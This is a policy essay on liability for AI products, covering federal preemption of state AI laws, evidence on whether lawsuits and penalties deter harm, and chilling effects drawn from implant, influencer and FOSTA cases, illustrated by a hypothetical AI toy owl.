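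Goldman is probably right that the output is speech in the ordinary sense, but that settles less than he suggests, because courts sometimes award damages for harm that speech causes. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over a 14-year-old boy who died after imitating a dangerous practice described in a magazine. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), another appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it meant to help criminals. *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992) concerned an intermediary, a magazine that had carried a "gun for hire" advertisement. A reader hired the advertiser to kill a man, and the victim's sons won millions. The appeals court upheld the award because the danger was plain from the advertisement itself. If a website carried the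 same advertisement, Section 230 would probably end the case before a court reached the First Amendment.

A jury that finds the owl's filter defective is not punishing an opinion about matches. If the law barred toys for four-year-olds from explaining how to light them, adults could still read about it elsewhere. The free speech argument would be much stronger if a parent sued over opinions about religion in the owl's replies.

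The First Amendment gives paid promoters little protection. It doesn't protect false or misleading advertising, and courts fairly readily allow the government to require factual disclosures, such as whether a promoter was paid. An unpaid reviewer who says that an AI product seems safe to her is giving an opinion, and a state that tried to hold her liable for it would face a serious constitutional objection.

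### Federal override

Federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict, a principle lawyers call *preemption*. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Even when it doesn't, a state law gives way if a company can't obey both it and federal law, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Preemption could end claims against AI companies before a court decides whether they did anything wrong.

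Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. President Trump then tried to curb them through Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. The order threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept the burdensome laws. It also asked for draft legislation to override state AI laws, except those on child safety, which would presumably include a rule on talking toys.

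The order also told the FTC to explain when state laws that require companies to alter their models' "truthful outputs" conflict with the FTC Act. The FTC (2026) published its proposal in July after a vote of two to none. The FTC argues that a company may deceive its customers if it secretly steers a model towards ideological aims and away from accuracy, because customers expect objectivity. A state law that makes a company do this would conflict with the Act's ban on deception and be "impliedly preempted". The FTC gave the example of Colorado's AI Act, which it said appeared to force companies to change their models' output to suit the state's ideology.

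Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF answered that the FTC hadn't identified a single state law that requires anyone to deceive. They pointed out that Colorado's current statute requires documents, notices to consumers and a division of fault under existing discrimination law. They also argued that a policy statement can't override state law because it has no legal force. They cited the Federal Communications Commission, which issued a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and tried to enforce it against the cable company Comcast in 2008. A federal appeals court threw out its order against Comcast in 2010 because no statute authorized it. The executive order can't supply the missing authority either, and its request for legislation suggests that its drafters knew this.

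EPIC raises a more practical objection in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (EPIC, 2026). It argues that obeying a state law can't be deceptive, and that the FTC is discouraging companies from complying by hinting that it might prosecute those that do. A company that could face action from both the FTC and a state attorney general may well do what the FTC prefers, even if a court would eventually side with the state.

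On its face the proposal doesn't cover the burned girl's case, but its logic comes close. The owl's answer about matches was true, so a verdict that it should have refused to answer would, in a sense, be a state requiring a company to alter a truthful output. That argument should fail, because the FTC's theory depends on customers being misled, and a parent who buys a toy for a four-year-old expects it to hold some things back. Concealing the filter's weakness from that parent would more likely be deceptive than having the owl refuse to answer.

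Congress could override state AI laws, which the FTC can't do. A June 2026 House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan is also behind the CLAIM Act draft, which would make developers easier to sue, so she evidently sees no conflict between the two proposals.

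Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating an AI bill. It would require developers of the most capable models to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to a September Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not published the text by then, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported the same week that they still disagreed over how far the bill should go. In October the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

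The effect of a federal override on intermediaries would depend on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The federal medical device statute barred states from adding their own safety "requirements", and the Supreme Court held that these included the duties that juries enforce in injury cases, so he lost. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, a patient who had lost an arm after a drug was injected incorrectly kept her award. The federal drug statute had no such clause for prescription medicines, and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without breaking federal law.

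If Congress overrides state "requirements" for AI models, the developer could cite *Riegel* against the girl's family, and the toymaker would probably try to as well. If it overrides only state laws written specifically for AI, ordinary product law survives, along with the family's claims against the toymaker and the shop. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, might not survive, because it is a law about AI. A bill limited to catastrophic risks from the most capable models might leave AB 316 in place too, since a toy that helps a child find matches isn't the kind of catastrophe the senators mean.

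## What the record shows about deterrence

Liability deters when people avoid harmful conduct because they expect to be held liable for it. Compensating victims is a separate purpose. Punitive damages punish a toymaker for ignoring warnings, but they may or may not make anyone more careful. If the toymaker repairs the filter in its AI toy owl because shops returned their stock after a television report, the cause is publicity, and the toymaker might have done the same in a country with no product law.

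Lawyers call liability's effect on the defendant *specific deterrence* and its effect on everyone else *general deterrence*. General deterrence matters more for AI toys, since many firms can make one and few will ever be sued.

Deterrence is hard to observe because there is no accident to count when a cautious firm decides not to release a toy. The best evidence would come from a change in the law that raised expected liability for some firms but not for similar ones, along with a measure of both groups' conduct before and after, such as how often their toys give dangerous answers. This method, which economists call *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in one group with the change in the other, so that anything affecting both equally cancels out. The EU's new product liability rules may allow such a comparison, since some countries will adopt them later than others. The comparison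 would be imperfect, though, because a toymaker that improves a toy for a country with the new rules will probably sell the same toy in countries that haven't adopted them yet.

### Gains and sanctions

A seller that cares only about money will not make a false claim if its chance of getting caught is greater than the gain from the claim divided by the payment it would owe. If a lie about the filter earns the toymaker $100,000 and getting caught would cost it $400,000, any chance above 25% is enough to deter it. If getting caught would cost only $100,000, the toymaker would lose nothing by lying, even if it were certain to be caught.

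Few AI cases have reported figures for both what buyers lost and what the defendants gave up. The three in the table are all FTC cases against companies that promised buyers an income.

| Company | Buyers' payments or losses | Judgment | What the defendants gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air AI | About $19 million | $18 million | $50,000 |
| Growth Cave | Nearly $50 million | $48.6 million | Assets worth millions |
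| Automators | $22 million | $21.8 million | Assets worth millions |

Each judgment is about as large as the buyers' losses, because the FTC was mostly seeking refunds. A refund, even one paid in full, deters only a seller that is sure of getting caught. If half of such sellers escape, a judgment has to be twice what the seller took in to deter them.

These defendants paid far less than the full amount. A $50,000 payment would not deter a scheme that takes in $19 million, even if its owners were certain to be caught. Takings aren't profit, and Air AI ran out of cash, but if its owners kept even a tenth of the money, they kept 38 times what they had to pay. The FTC announced that Growth Cave's two chief executives must sell assets that include a multimillion-dollar house. Mondaq's *FTC Settlement Targets Deceptive Business Opportunity and Credit Repair Scheme* puts the judgment at $48.6 million,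 so if the assets raise $10 million, the sanction is about a fifth of the judgment. The FTC also suspended part of the Automators judgment because the defendants couldn't pay.

The FTC can collect only what is left, so an owner who spends the takings as they arrive risks less than one who saves them. Judgment-proof firms, which can't pay what a court orders, are usually poor because of bad luck or the design of the business, but a fraudster can become judgment-proof by spending the money. The FTC can sometimes recover money that has passed to someone else. In the case of FBA Machine, which sold online stores, the owner's spouse also had to surrender funds, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

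Non-monetary sanctions matter more to people who can't pay, and prison can deter them. Air AI's owners are banned from selling business opportunities, and Kubient's former chief executive received a year and a day in prison. Still, Air AI's owners had been making their claims since at least February 2023, according to the FTC, and they continued after the agency sued Automators that August over similar promises.

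The gain from AI washing aimed at investors is harder to measure than the penalty. *Caught up in the AI rat race* compared companies' rank among their peers on disclosed AI investment with their rank on actual AI investment. It found that companies that exaggerated under pressure from their peers attracted more capital, although they operated less efficiently. If the extra capital runs to millions, penalties like Delphia's $225,000 are small by comparison.

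Paid promoters have faced sanctions that are larger in proportion to their gains. Kim Kardashian agreed to pay a $1 million penalty and $260,000 for her fee with interest, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Fines Kim Kardashian for Promoting Digital Asset on Instagram*. The total was about five times her $250,000 fee, so a 20% chance of being caught should have been enough to deter her.

The real chance is probably far lower, at least for the FTC's similar rules on consumer products. In *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (2025), Ershov, He and Seiler estimated that Twitter users posted about 19 million undisclosed advertisements mentioning 268 large brands between 2014 and 2021. They report that the FTC learns of violations mainly from complaints and has never fined an influencer. The only brand to pay a fine was the tea company Teami, which paid $1 million. They consider that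 small because a celebrity can charge about $250,000 for one post.

### Changes that followed lawsuits

Character.AI has restricted minors twice, once on the day in October 2024 that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, it introduced measures that day to block sexual conversations with minors. It almost certainly designed them earlier, so it was probably reacting to the death, or to a lawsuit or news story it expected.

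On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that it would limit them to two hours a day at first, and less as the date approached. More families had sued by then, but the company had other reasons to act. Its statement mentioned questions from regulators, according to MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025). The FTC had demanded information from makers of companion chatbots in September, and the day before the announcement Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

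The company may also have given up fairly little by making the change. In November 2026 about 2.1 million of the platform's 21 million US accounts belonged to registered minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). If a company can reduce its most dangerous lawsuits by giving up a tenth of its users, it doesn't need to fear them very much. The ban may not have worked, either. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would check ages. A year later 40 attorneys general warned that the limits were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer of the company could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*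 (2026).

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising or selling an insolvent company, on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, mainly blames the costs, since the company was burning cash regardless of the legal pressure. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and an opening bid of $20 million for the company's assets.

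Character.AI's two founders returned to Google two months before Garcia sued, so the company they had left bore most of the consequences. Other founders could conclude that leaving before a lawsuit limits their exposure. But the two were also defendants, and what they or Google paid in the settlement is not public.

OpenAI's parental controls closely followed a lawsuit. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. On 2 September OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, and it released them on 29 September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The suit probably hastened the release, but OpenAI had presumably begun planning the controls earlier, because it mentioned them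 in a post on the day the Raines sued. In addition, 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety the day before the suit.

With Grok, the restrictions came before the first class action. Sexual images of real people spread on X around the turn of the year. On 9 January 2026 Grok's image generation on X became available only to paying subscribers, and on 14 January X announced that Grok would stop editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The class action came on 23 January, so it can't have caused either change, though xAI may have expected it. Governments were the more immediate threat. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by then, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation. Blocking a service ends its revenue in that country at once, whereas a class action may take years.

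All these companies were developers changing their own products. Intermediaries have acted under less legal pressure and often more quickly. The retailers that pulled talking toys within days of PIRG's report faced no claim from an injured child. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported more than 100 listings for nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple removed 28 apps, and Google suspended others. Section 230 probably protects the stores from liability for listing an app, and their own rules already banned nudify apps, so embarrassment explains their response better than deterrence does.

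In the same month, three US senators asked both companies to remove X and Grok, but both apps stayed in the stores. Removing an obscure nudify app does a store almost no harm, while removing X would have brought it into conflict with one of the world's richest men. Publicity seems to work on intermediaries mainly when they lose little by complying. Liability could in principle work when they have more to lose, but no court has yet ordered an app store to pay damages for what a chatbot did.

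### Safety after bad publicity

The radiation scare of 2009 shows how much publicity can do without any change in liability rules. That October, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had reconfigured a scanner incorrectly and given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. More accidents came to light, and the *New York Times* ran over 20 articles on medical radiation in two years.

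*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) used the radiation scare to test whether fear of a product makes its manufacturers invest in safety. It compared eight US patent categories for radiation safety with 132 other categories for the same kinds of device, from 2005 to 2015. After 2010, the safety categories averaged about 1.8 more patents a year each than the comparison predicted, an increase of about 110%. The scare might also have reduced patenting in the other categories, which would exaggerate the effect, so Galasso and Luo tried different comparison groups. The increase was then between 56% and 87%, and still 36% when they left out every firm that patented in both groups. Applications to sell new radiation devices also rose by about 30% relative to other devices.

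The hospital was roughly in the position of an integrator that misconfigures someone else's model. The scanners' manufacturers added alerts even though the Food and Drug Administration found that they had broken no rules. Companies uninvolved in the accidents innovated as well. Hospitals had become more willing to pay for safety, and a larger share of them replaced or upgraded their scanners.

When an AI company adds a safeguard after a lawsuit, customers' fears may fully explain the change, even if expected damages played no part. These two causes are hard to separate completely, because a hospital may want a safer scanner partly to avoid being sued itself. Customer pressure also depends on buyers understanding what they are buying. Hospitals employ physicists who can assess a scanner, but a parent in a toy shop has no way to compare the filters in two toy owls.

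### Influencers after the rules tightened

Research on influencers measures promoters' conduct more directly, and the results are discouraging. Germany clarified in October 2016 that its advertising disclosure rules applied to social media, and court cases and fines against influencers followed in 2017. In *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, Ershov and Mitchell (2025) compared Instagram influencers in Germany with those in Spain, which had no such rules, before and after the change.

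According to their 2021 draft, they matched about 600 German influencers with about 600 similar Spanish ones, all from a random sample of 12,000, and followed their posts from 2014 to 2020. Software identified sponsored posts by their wording, whether or not they were labelled. German influencers labelled far more of their advertisements after the change, but they also posted 12% more sponsored content, and followers saw a larger share of undisclosed advertising than before.

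Ershov and Mitchell argue that when some advertisements carry a label, followers are more inclined to think unlabelled posts are sincere, so hiding a payment becomes more profitable. Their data fit this explanation, since undisclosed advertisements gained likes relative to ordinary posts. A loosely enforced disclosure rule can therefore make the remaining violations more rewarding.

The American trend is slightly better but starts from a very low base. Ershov and colleagues found that the average brand's share of undisclosed advertisements fell from 98.4% in 2014 to 94.4% in 2021, while the FTC issued clearer rules and sent more warnings. Disclosure more than tripled but remained rare. The study had no comparison group, so something other than the FTC's actions may explain the improvement. The estimated share also depends on how well software recognises hidden advertisements, though a method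 designed to undercount them still classified 82% of all sponsored posts as undisclosed.

One test comes close to measuring compliance directly. In December 2019 the FTC told influencers to put the disclosure at the start of a post. Only nine of the 268 brands showed a sharp shift in where the disclosure appeared. These were mostly older companies, such as Disney and Best Buy, and they also began to disclose more of their advertisements. Established companies seem to respond to guidance that newer brands ignore, so AI start-ups may ignore it too.

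Sometimes disclosure becomes more common but remains easy to miss. *Is this an ad?*, a study of Instagram before and after a change in the law, found that the share of posts with no disclosure fell by about 25 percentage points. Nearly all the improvement came from advertising terms in the text, and 87% of those were at the end of the caption, where people reading on a phone don't initially see them.

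### Crypto promoters and AI firms

The SEC's cases against celebrities are a useful test of general deterrence because they were widely publicized. In 2018 the SEC charged the boxer Floyd Mayweather and the music producer DJ Khaled with promoting crypto tokens without disclosing their pay. Those cases did not deter Kim Kardashian, who settled similar charges over a 2021 promotion. In March 2023, five months after her settlement, the SEC announced actions against eight more celebrities, most of whom agreed to pay a total of $400,000, according to ProMarket's *Crypto Influencers Give Poor Investment Advice and the SEC Is Taking Notice* (2023).

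Celebrity promotion may well have declined after that, but crypto prices had crashed and FTX had collapsed, so there was less money to pay celebrities. Research on such endorsements mostly concerns the harm they do. White and Wilkoff, in work described in University of Nevada, Reno's *Research from College of Business explores impact of celebrity endorsement of cryptocurrency*, examined 21 celebrities who endorsed new coins between 2016 and 2018. The coins they endorsed raised more money and were more likely to be scams. That is a strong reason to deter such endorsements, but it doesn't show whether anyone was deterred.

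The clearest sign of people retreating from legal risk involves licensed professionals. Babolmorad, Bossaerts and Massoud (2025) found that professionals' activity in investment discussions on social media sites such as StockTwits fell sharply after 2018, which they attribute to pressure from the SEC. Professionals have careers to lose and are easy for the agency to identify. But their retreat counts as deterrence only if the posts they stopped making were harmful. They tended to avoid emotionally charged posts, so their silence may have left investors with worse advice.

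No published study appears to compare AI firms' conduct before and after enforcement. The closest is *The Cost of AI Washing* (Zhang and Damani, 2026), which examines the prices of AI-branded crypto tokens around three SEC actions over AI washing in 2024 and 2025. The AI tokens fell significantly more than matched tokens after the early actions, but the effect had weakened by the third. So a case against one company can lower the prices of other issuers' AI-branded tokens, at least for a while. The price data don't show whether those issuers then made more honest claims.

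PIRG's annual toy tests could eventually provide the missing measure of conduct, since testers ask toys similar questions every year. But the tests cover only a handful of toys, and Kumma's improvement between two of them came after a news story and a suspension by OpenAI, with a sales moratorium in California still to come. Separating the effects of these events would require testing many more toys.

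### Private suits and secret settlements

Because agencies collect so little, some lawyers put more faith in private claims. An injured person can seek the whole loss plus punitive damages without waiting for an agency to act. Radtke compares Germany, where private parties enforce the influencer rules, with the United States, where an agency does, and points out that private enforcement isn't limited by an authority's resources.

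Figures that Ershov and colleagues collected from earlier research are consistent with this. Between 40% and 60% of German Instagram influencers' advertisements were undisclosed. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2024) reports a share of 88% in a sample of 100 American influencers. This is only mild support, because the studies used different methods, German rules are more specific, and about half of the German advertisements were still undisclosed.

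Private suits also bring out facts that agencies can use. Several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued, and Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul's office says the states found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Without Garcia's suit, the states might never have investigated.

The main objection to relying on private suits for deterrence is that they usually end in confidential settlements. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, just as the social media companies were about to face a jury (Miller 2026, *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*). OpenAI and Meta, which faced similar claims, were watching the outcome closely, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. The secret terms limited what they could learn from it.

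The size of a settlement matters a great deal to a firm deciding on precautions. Suppose the toymaker hears that a rival has settled with a burned child's family. If such a case costs $5 million, the first round of tests on the owl's filter costs $90,000 and saves the toymaker $150,000 in expected liability. If the case costs $50,000, the same tests save only $1,500. When the settlement is confidential, the toymaker can't tell from a headline whether the tests are worth the money.

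The secrecy is only partial, because Garcia's complaint and Judge Conway's ruling are public. Other companies know what she alleged and that a judge let most of it proceed. Lawyers who handle many such cases learn what they usually settle for. Insurers learn this too, and can raise premiums for every chatbot company to reflect it, unless they exclude AI from their policies altogether.

By contrast, the terms of Meta's August 2026 settlements with the states are public, and AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) reviews them in detail. The thousands of private suits already pending probably helped persuade Meta to negotiate. Part of Meta's payment depends on whether its rivals accept similar terms, so the states aren't relying on Meta's example alone to deter those rivals.

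## What is known about chilling effects

A *chilling effect* occurs when people abandon lawful and useful activity because they fear liability. For example, a shop might drop every talking toy, including the well-tested ones, because its owner has read about a lawsuit. But if a toymaker drops a talking owl because the burns it causes outweigh its value to families, liability has worked as intended. An outsider can't easily tell the two cases apart, since a product disappears in both.

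A higher price isn't a chilling effect in itself. Strict liability adds $1 to the price of a tested owl, which only covers the burns that still happen after testing. A family that won't pay it values the owl at less than its full cost, burns included. The price is too high only if it covers much more than the harm, such as heavy legal fees.

Companies that face liability have a reason to predict a chilling effect whether or not they expect one, so their predictions should also be discounted somewhat. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's 2025 AI safety law lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. The lobbying suggests that the companies expected liability to cost them money, but it is not evidence that useful products would have disappeared.

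### Why intermediaries may overreact

Suppose a well-made toy owl is worth $30 more to a family than its price. The toymaker earns $20 on it and the shop earns $3. Burns cost $1 an owl on average, but the shop can't judge the risk and fears they will cost $4. Selling the owl would leave the family, the toymaker and the shop $52 better off in total, even after the burns. But the shop stops selling it, because the $4 it fears losing is more than the $3 it earns. The toymaker would have carried on, because it earns $20.

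The toymaker could offer the shop a larger margin or an indemnity. But the shop would have to trust the toymaker to be solvent when a claim arrived, and negotiating over a few hundred toy owls may cost more than they earn. The shop also risks a lawsuit if it sells a toy that burns a child, but not if it refuses a good toy.

### Five cents' worth of polymer

The closest natural experiment concerns medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek made the leading American implant for damaged jaw joints. Surgeons liked it at first, but the implants began to break up and damage bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied Vitek with about five cents' worth of polymer per implant.

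According to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), DuPont faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from the material at issue. The law already protected suppliers of sound components, under much the same rule an AI developer would rely on today, but DuPont had no cheap way to use that protection.

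In a January 1993 letter reprinted by Galasso and Luo, DuPont told its customers that it would phase out sales for permanent implants within about a year. It wrote of the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped such sales. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Many of the rest demanded strong indemnities and proof of insurance. Polymer suppliers could easily leave the implant market because it was worth only about 0.005% of what they earned elsewhere.

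Galasso and Luo measured how this affected implant makers. They sorted about 2,700 narrow classes of medical device patents into implant classes, where at least 80% of the patents concerned implants, and all others, and compared the two groups from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits, so that any fall in patenting would more probably reflect the loss of suppliers. After 1990 the average implant class produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than expected from the comparison, a drop of 36%. The gap appeared in 1990 and widened until 1995.

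Galasso and Luo found no significant relative fall in the number of implant operations, which makes it less likely that patients' fear of implants caused the drop in patenting. Implant makers' fear of being sued also seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. Patenting fell significantly further among American firms than among foreign ones, which faced the same liability law when they sold in the United States but could more easily buy materials from suppliers abroad. The decline included the most heavily cited patents, so the lost inventions weren't only minor ones. Although the suits targeted DuPont as a supplier, the lost innovation was further down the supply chain, and DuPont's own polymer patenting didn't fall.

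Galasso and Luo estimate the loss at $4.1 billion a year or more for four kinds of implant. That figure is illustrative and doesn't fully count the injuries the missing devices might have caused, and a surgeon in 1990 would have had good reason to want fewer implants like Vitek's.

### What happened after the 1998 Act

Congress responded in August 1998 with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. It lets suppliers of raw materials and components for implants leave a lawsuit early if they didn't take part in designing, testing or producing the implant and the material itself wasn't defective. It applied to every suit filed from then on, even over earlier injuries. Over the next 18 years, suppliers invoked it in five cases and won all five. In *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, the insurer Medmarc warns that suppliers can fall outside the act's protection and may still have legal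 fees when they are inside it.

Implant patenting began to recover soon after the Act and returned to its earlier level, relative to patenting of other devices, within four or five years. It never rose above that level, which suggests that the inventions missing from the 1990s were lost rather than delayed. The evidence that the Act caused the recovery is much weaker than the evidence for the fall. The difference between the periods before and after the Act is significant only at the 10% level, and the recovery may also be due to implant makers finding other materials and offering suppliers better indemnities.

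### When the maker is the one sued

Suits against the firm that made the product seem to do less damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. During mass litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the category at issue. Other firms in that category also became less likely to apply, but by a smaller amount. The effect didn't spread to neighbouring categories, and it ended soon after the litigation did. Patenting didn't slow, and the devices companies introduced during and after the suits were safer than earlier ones.

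The law of evidence may explain part of the delay. In some states a claimant can use a redesign to argue that the original was defective, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a case. A toymaker in that position might put off repairing its filter, which would be bad for the children who already own the owl.

Moderate liability may encourage research. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared the liability costs of large American manufacturers in the 1980s with their spending on research and development. At the average level of liability, these costs were associated with about 15% more research spending relative to firm size. The relationship turned negative only where liability costs were very high. Comparing firms at one time can't prove that liability caused the extra research, since inventive firms may also sell riskier products. But Galasso and Luo also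 cite their earlier finding that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, presumably because doctors then had less reason to buy safer equipment.

### Whether an AI model is like a polymer

Galasso and Luo suggest that their result could apply to AI. They expect a chilling effect where large firms supply a general-purpose input to many small ones that would go bankrupt after a serious claim, and where nobody can predict the harm well enough to cover it fully in a contract. The owl fits that description. The developer of its AI model sells the same model to thousands of businesses, knows little about toys, and would be the obvious defendant if the toymaker went bankrupt.

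Suppose the developer expects to pay the whole $5 million award in that event. With a 4% chance of an award, its expected liability is $200,000, which a $90,000 filter would reduce to $50,000. The toymaker pays the developer $60,000 a year, so the developer loses money with or without the filter and refuses the customer, as DuPont did.

However, one filter can serve many customers. If the developer supplies 20 similar toymakers, the filter costs $4,500 for each, and the total cost per customer falls to $54,500. That is just below the fee, so the developer might stay and build the filter, depending on what the model costs to run. DuPont had no similar fix available, because its polymer wasn't defective and improving it wouldn't have made the jaw implants safe.

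An AI developer also supplies more of the dangerous part than DuPont did, because its model composes the sentence about matches, while DuPont's polymer didn't determine the shape of the implant. The developer can monitor requests and cut off customers, which a company that sells material through wholesalers can't do. These differences make it more reasonable to hold an AI developer responsible for some harms, and they give the developer ways to respond without leaving the market.

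Some implant makers had no other source for their materials when suppliers withdrew, but a toymaker that loses access to one AI model can usually find another within days. Withdrawal by AI developers would therefore probably suppress fewer products than withdrawal by implant suppliers did. The availability of other models would probably also limit how many children a withdrawal protects. The analogy with implants seems strongest for uses that bring a developer little money and a lot of risk, such as toys, medical advice and companionship for teenagers. Developers are much less likely to stop selling to businesses altogether, because many of them depend on those sales.

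### Platforms after FOSTA

The best-studied case involving online platforms is the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2018, or FOSTA. It removed Section 230's protection from platforms that knowingly assist, support or facilitate sex trafficking. It also criminalized running a platform with intent to promote prostitution, with up to 25 years in prison for the worst cases.

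The Senate passed the bill on 21 March 2018. Two days later, before the president had signed it, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its American personals section. TheBlaze's *Craigslist pulls personal ads section after Congress passes new sex-trafficking law* (2018) reproduces Craigslist's explanation that any service can be misused and that it couldn't take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services". Like the shop, Craigslist weighed a small section against the whole company. The closure wasn't a pure chilling effect, because advertisements for paid sex vastly outnumbered genuine personals, but people looking for a date also lost the section.

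Other platforms removed lawful material. Olanrewaju (2025), in *The Impact of a Bad [Flawed] Internet Law*, a review for the campaign group Fight for the Future, reports that Reddit began deleting content pre-emptively and that Google removed adult content from users' Drive accounts. The group opposes the law, but it plausibly argues that platforms found it easier to comply too much than to comply exactly.

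The law's other effects are hard to measure because the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertisements, on 6 April, five days before FOSTA took effect. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that nobody could trace changes in the market to one event or the other. Together, the seizure and the law led many operators to move their sites abroad. Investigators then found it harder to gather evidence, because Backpage had generally answered legal requests, whereas requests to foreign sites could take months or years.

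By March 2021, prosecutors had brought only one case under FOSTA's provision for aggravated offences, and no court had awarded damages under the law. Prosecutors had other statutes that worked, such as those on racketeering and money laundering. Platforms changed their conduct a great deal in response to FOSTA even though it was rarely enforced. For Craigslist, at least, the timing and its own statement suggest that it was responding to FOSTA rather than to the Backpage seizure.

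It is less clear whether the law reduced trafficking. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, by Zeng, Smith and Danaher, compared cities that had relied heavily on Craigslist and Backpage with cities that had relied on them less. It found no effect on reported trafficking cases or prostitution arrests, and no sign of the rise in murders or rapes of women that some opponents had feared. Within a month, other sites had gained nearly as many advertisements and visitors as Craigslist and Backpage had lost.

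By contrast, a later draft, Zeng, Chen and colleagues' *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, reports that prices for people in the youngest group on two review sites rose by 7% to 17% relative to others. The researchers took this as a sign that fewer trafficked minors were on offer. The sites don't list anyone as under 18, so the researchers had to infer which people might be minors, and the work was unfinished. Still, several surviving sites tightened their rules on minors, so the law may have achieved some of its purpose.

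Some of FOSTA's harm fell on people the law was not aimed at. In a survey of online sex workers, 21% said they had lost access to safety resources, such as lists of violent clients, according to the Daily Dot. Such surveys tend to reach the people most affected, so the figure may be too high. Research on the law also leaves out its harm to speech, as Goldman points out in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*. That gap is probably hard to fix, because nobody counts the posts that a platform never allowed.

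The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a newer law on sexual deepfakes, has had similar results. It made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. MrDeepfakes, a large site, closed about a week after Congress passed the Act, though nobody has confirmed that the Act was the reason. CivitAI, which hosts downloadable image models, tightened its rules. But *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found no slowdown in overall activity, because users moved to other sites. In five of the seven cases it examined, the forums for such images grew faster than other forums on the same platforms.

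### Who might be chilled in AI

The argument that liability would have a chilling effect is perhaps strongest for hosts of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the summer of 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter urging lawmakers to prefer targeted measures to sweeping restrictions on such models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, so it isn't neutral. But Slater (2026) points out in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that many proposals assume one company makes a product and controls what happens to it downstream. A host can't recall a model from thousands of private computers or see what its users do with it. If it were liable for all those uses, it might reasonably stop hosting.

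Slater also describes how, in recent California debates, open-source developers pointed out these mismatches and lawmakers amended the bills without giving up their safety aims. This took legal and technical expertise, which a volunteer project doesn't always have.

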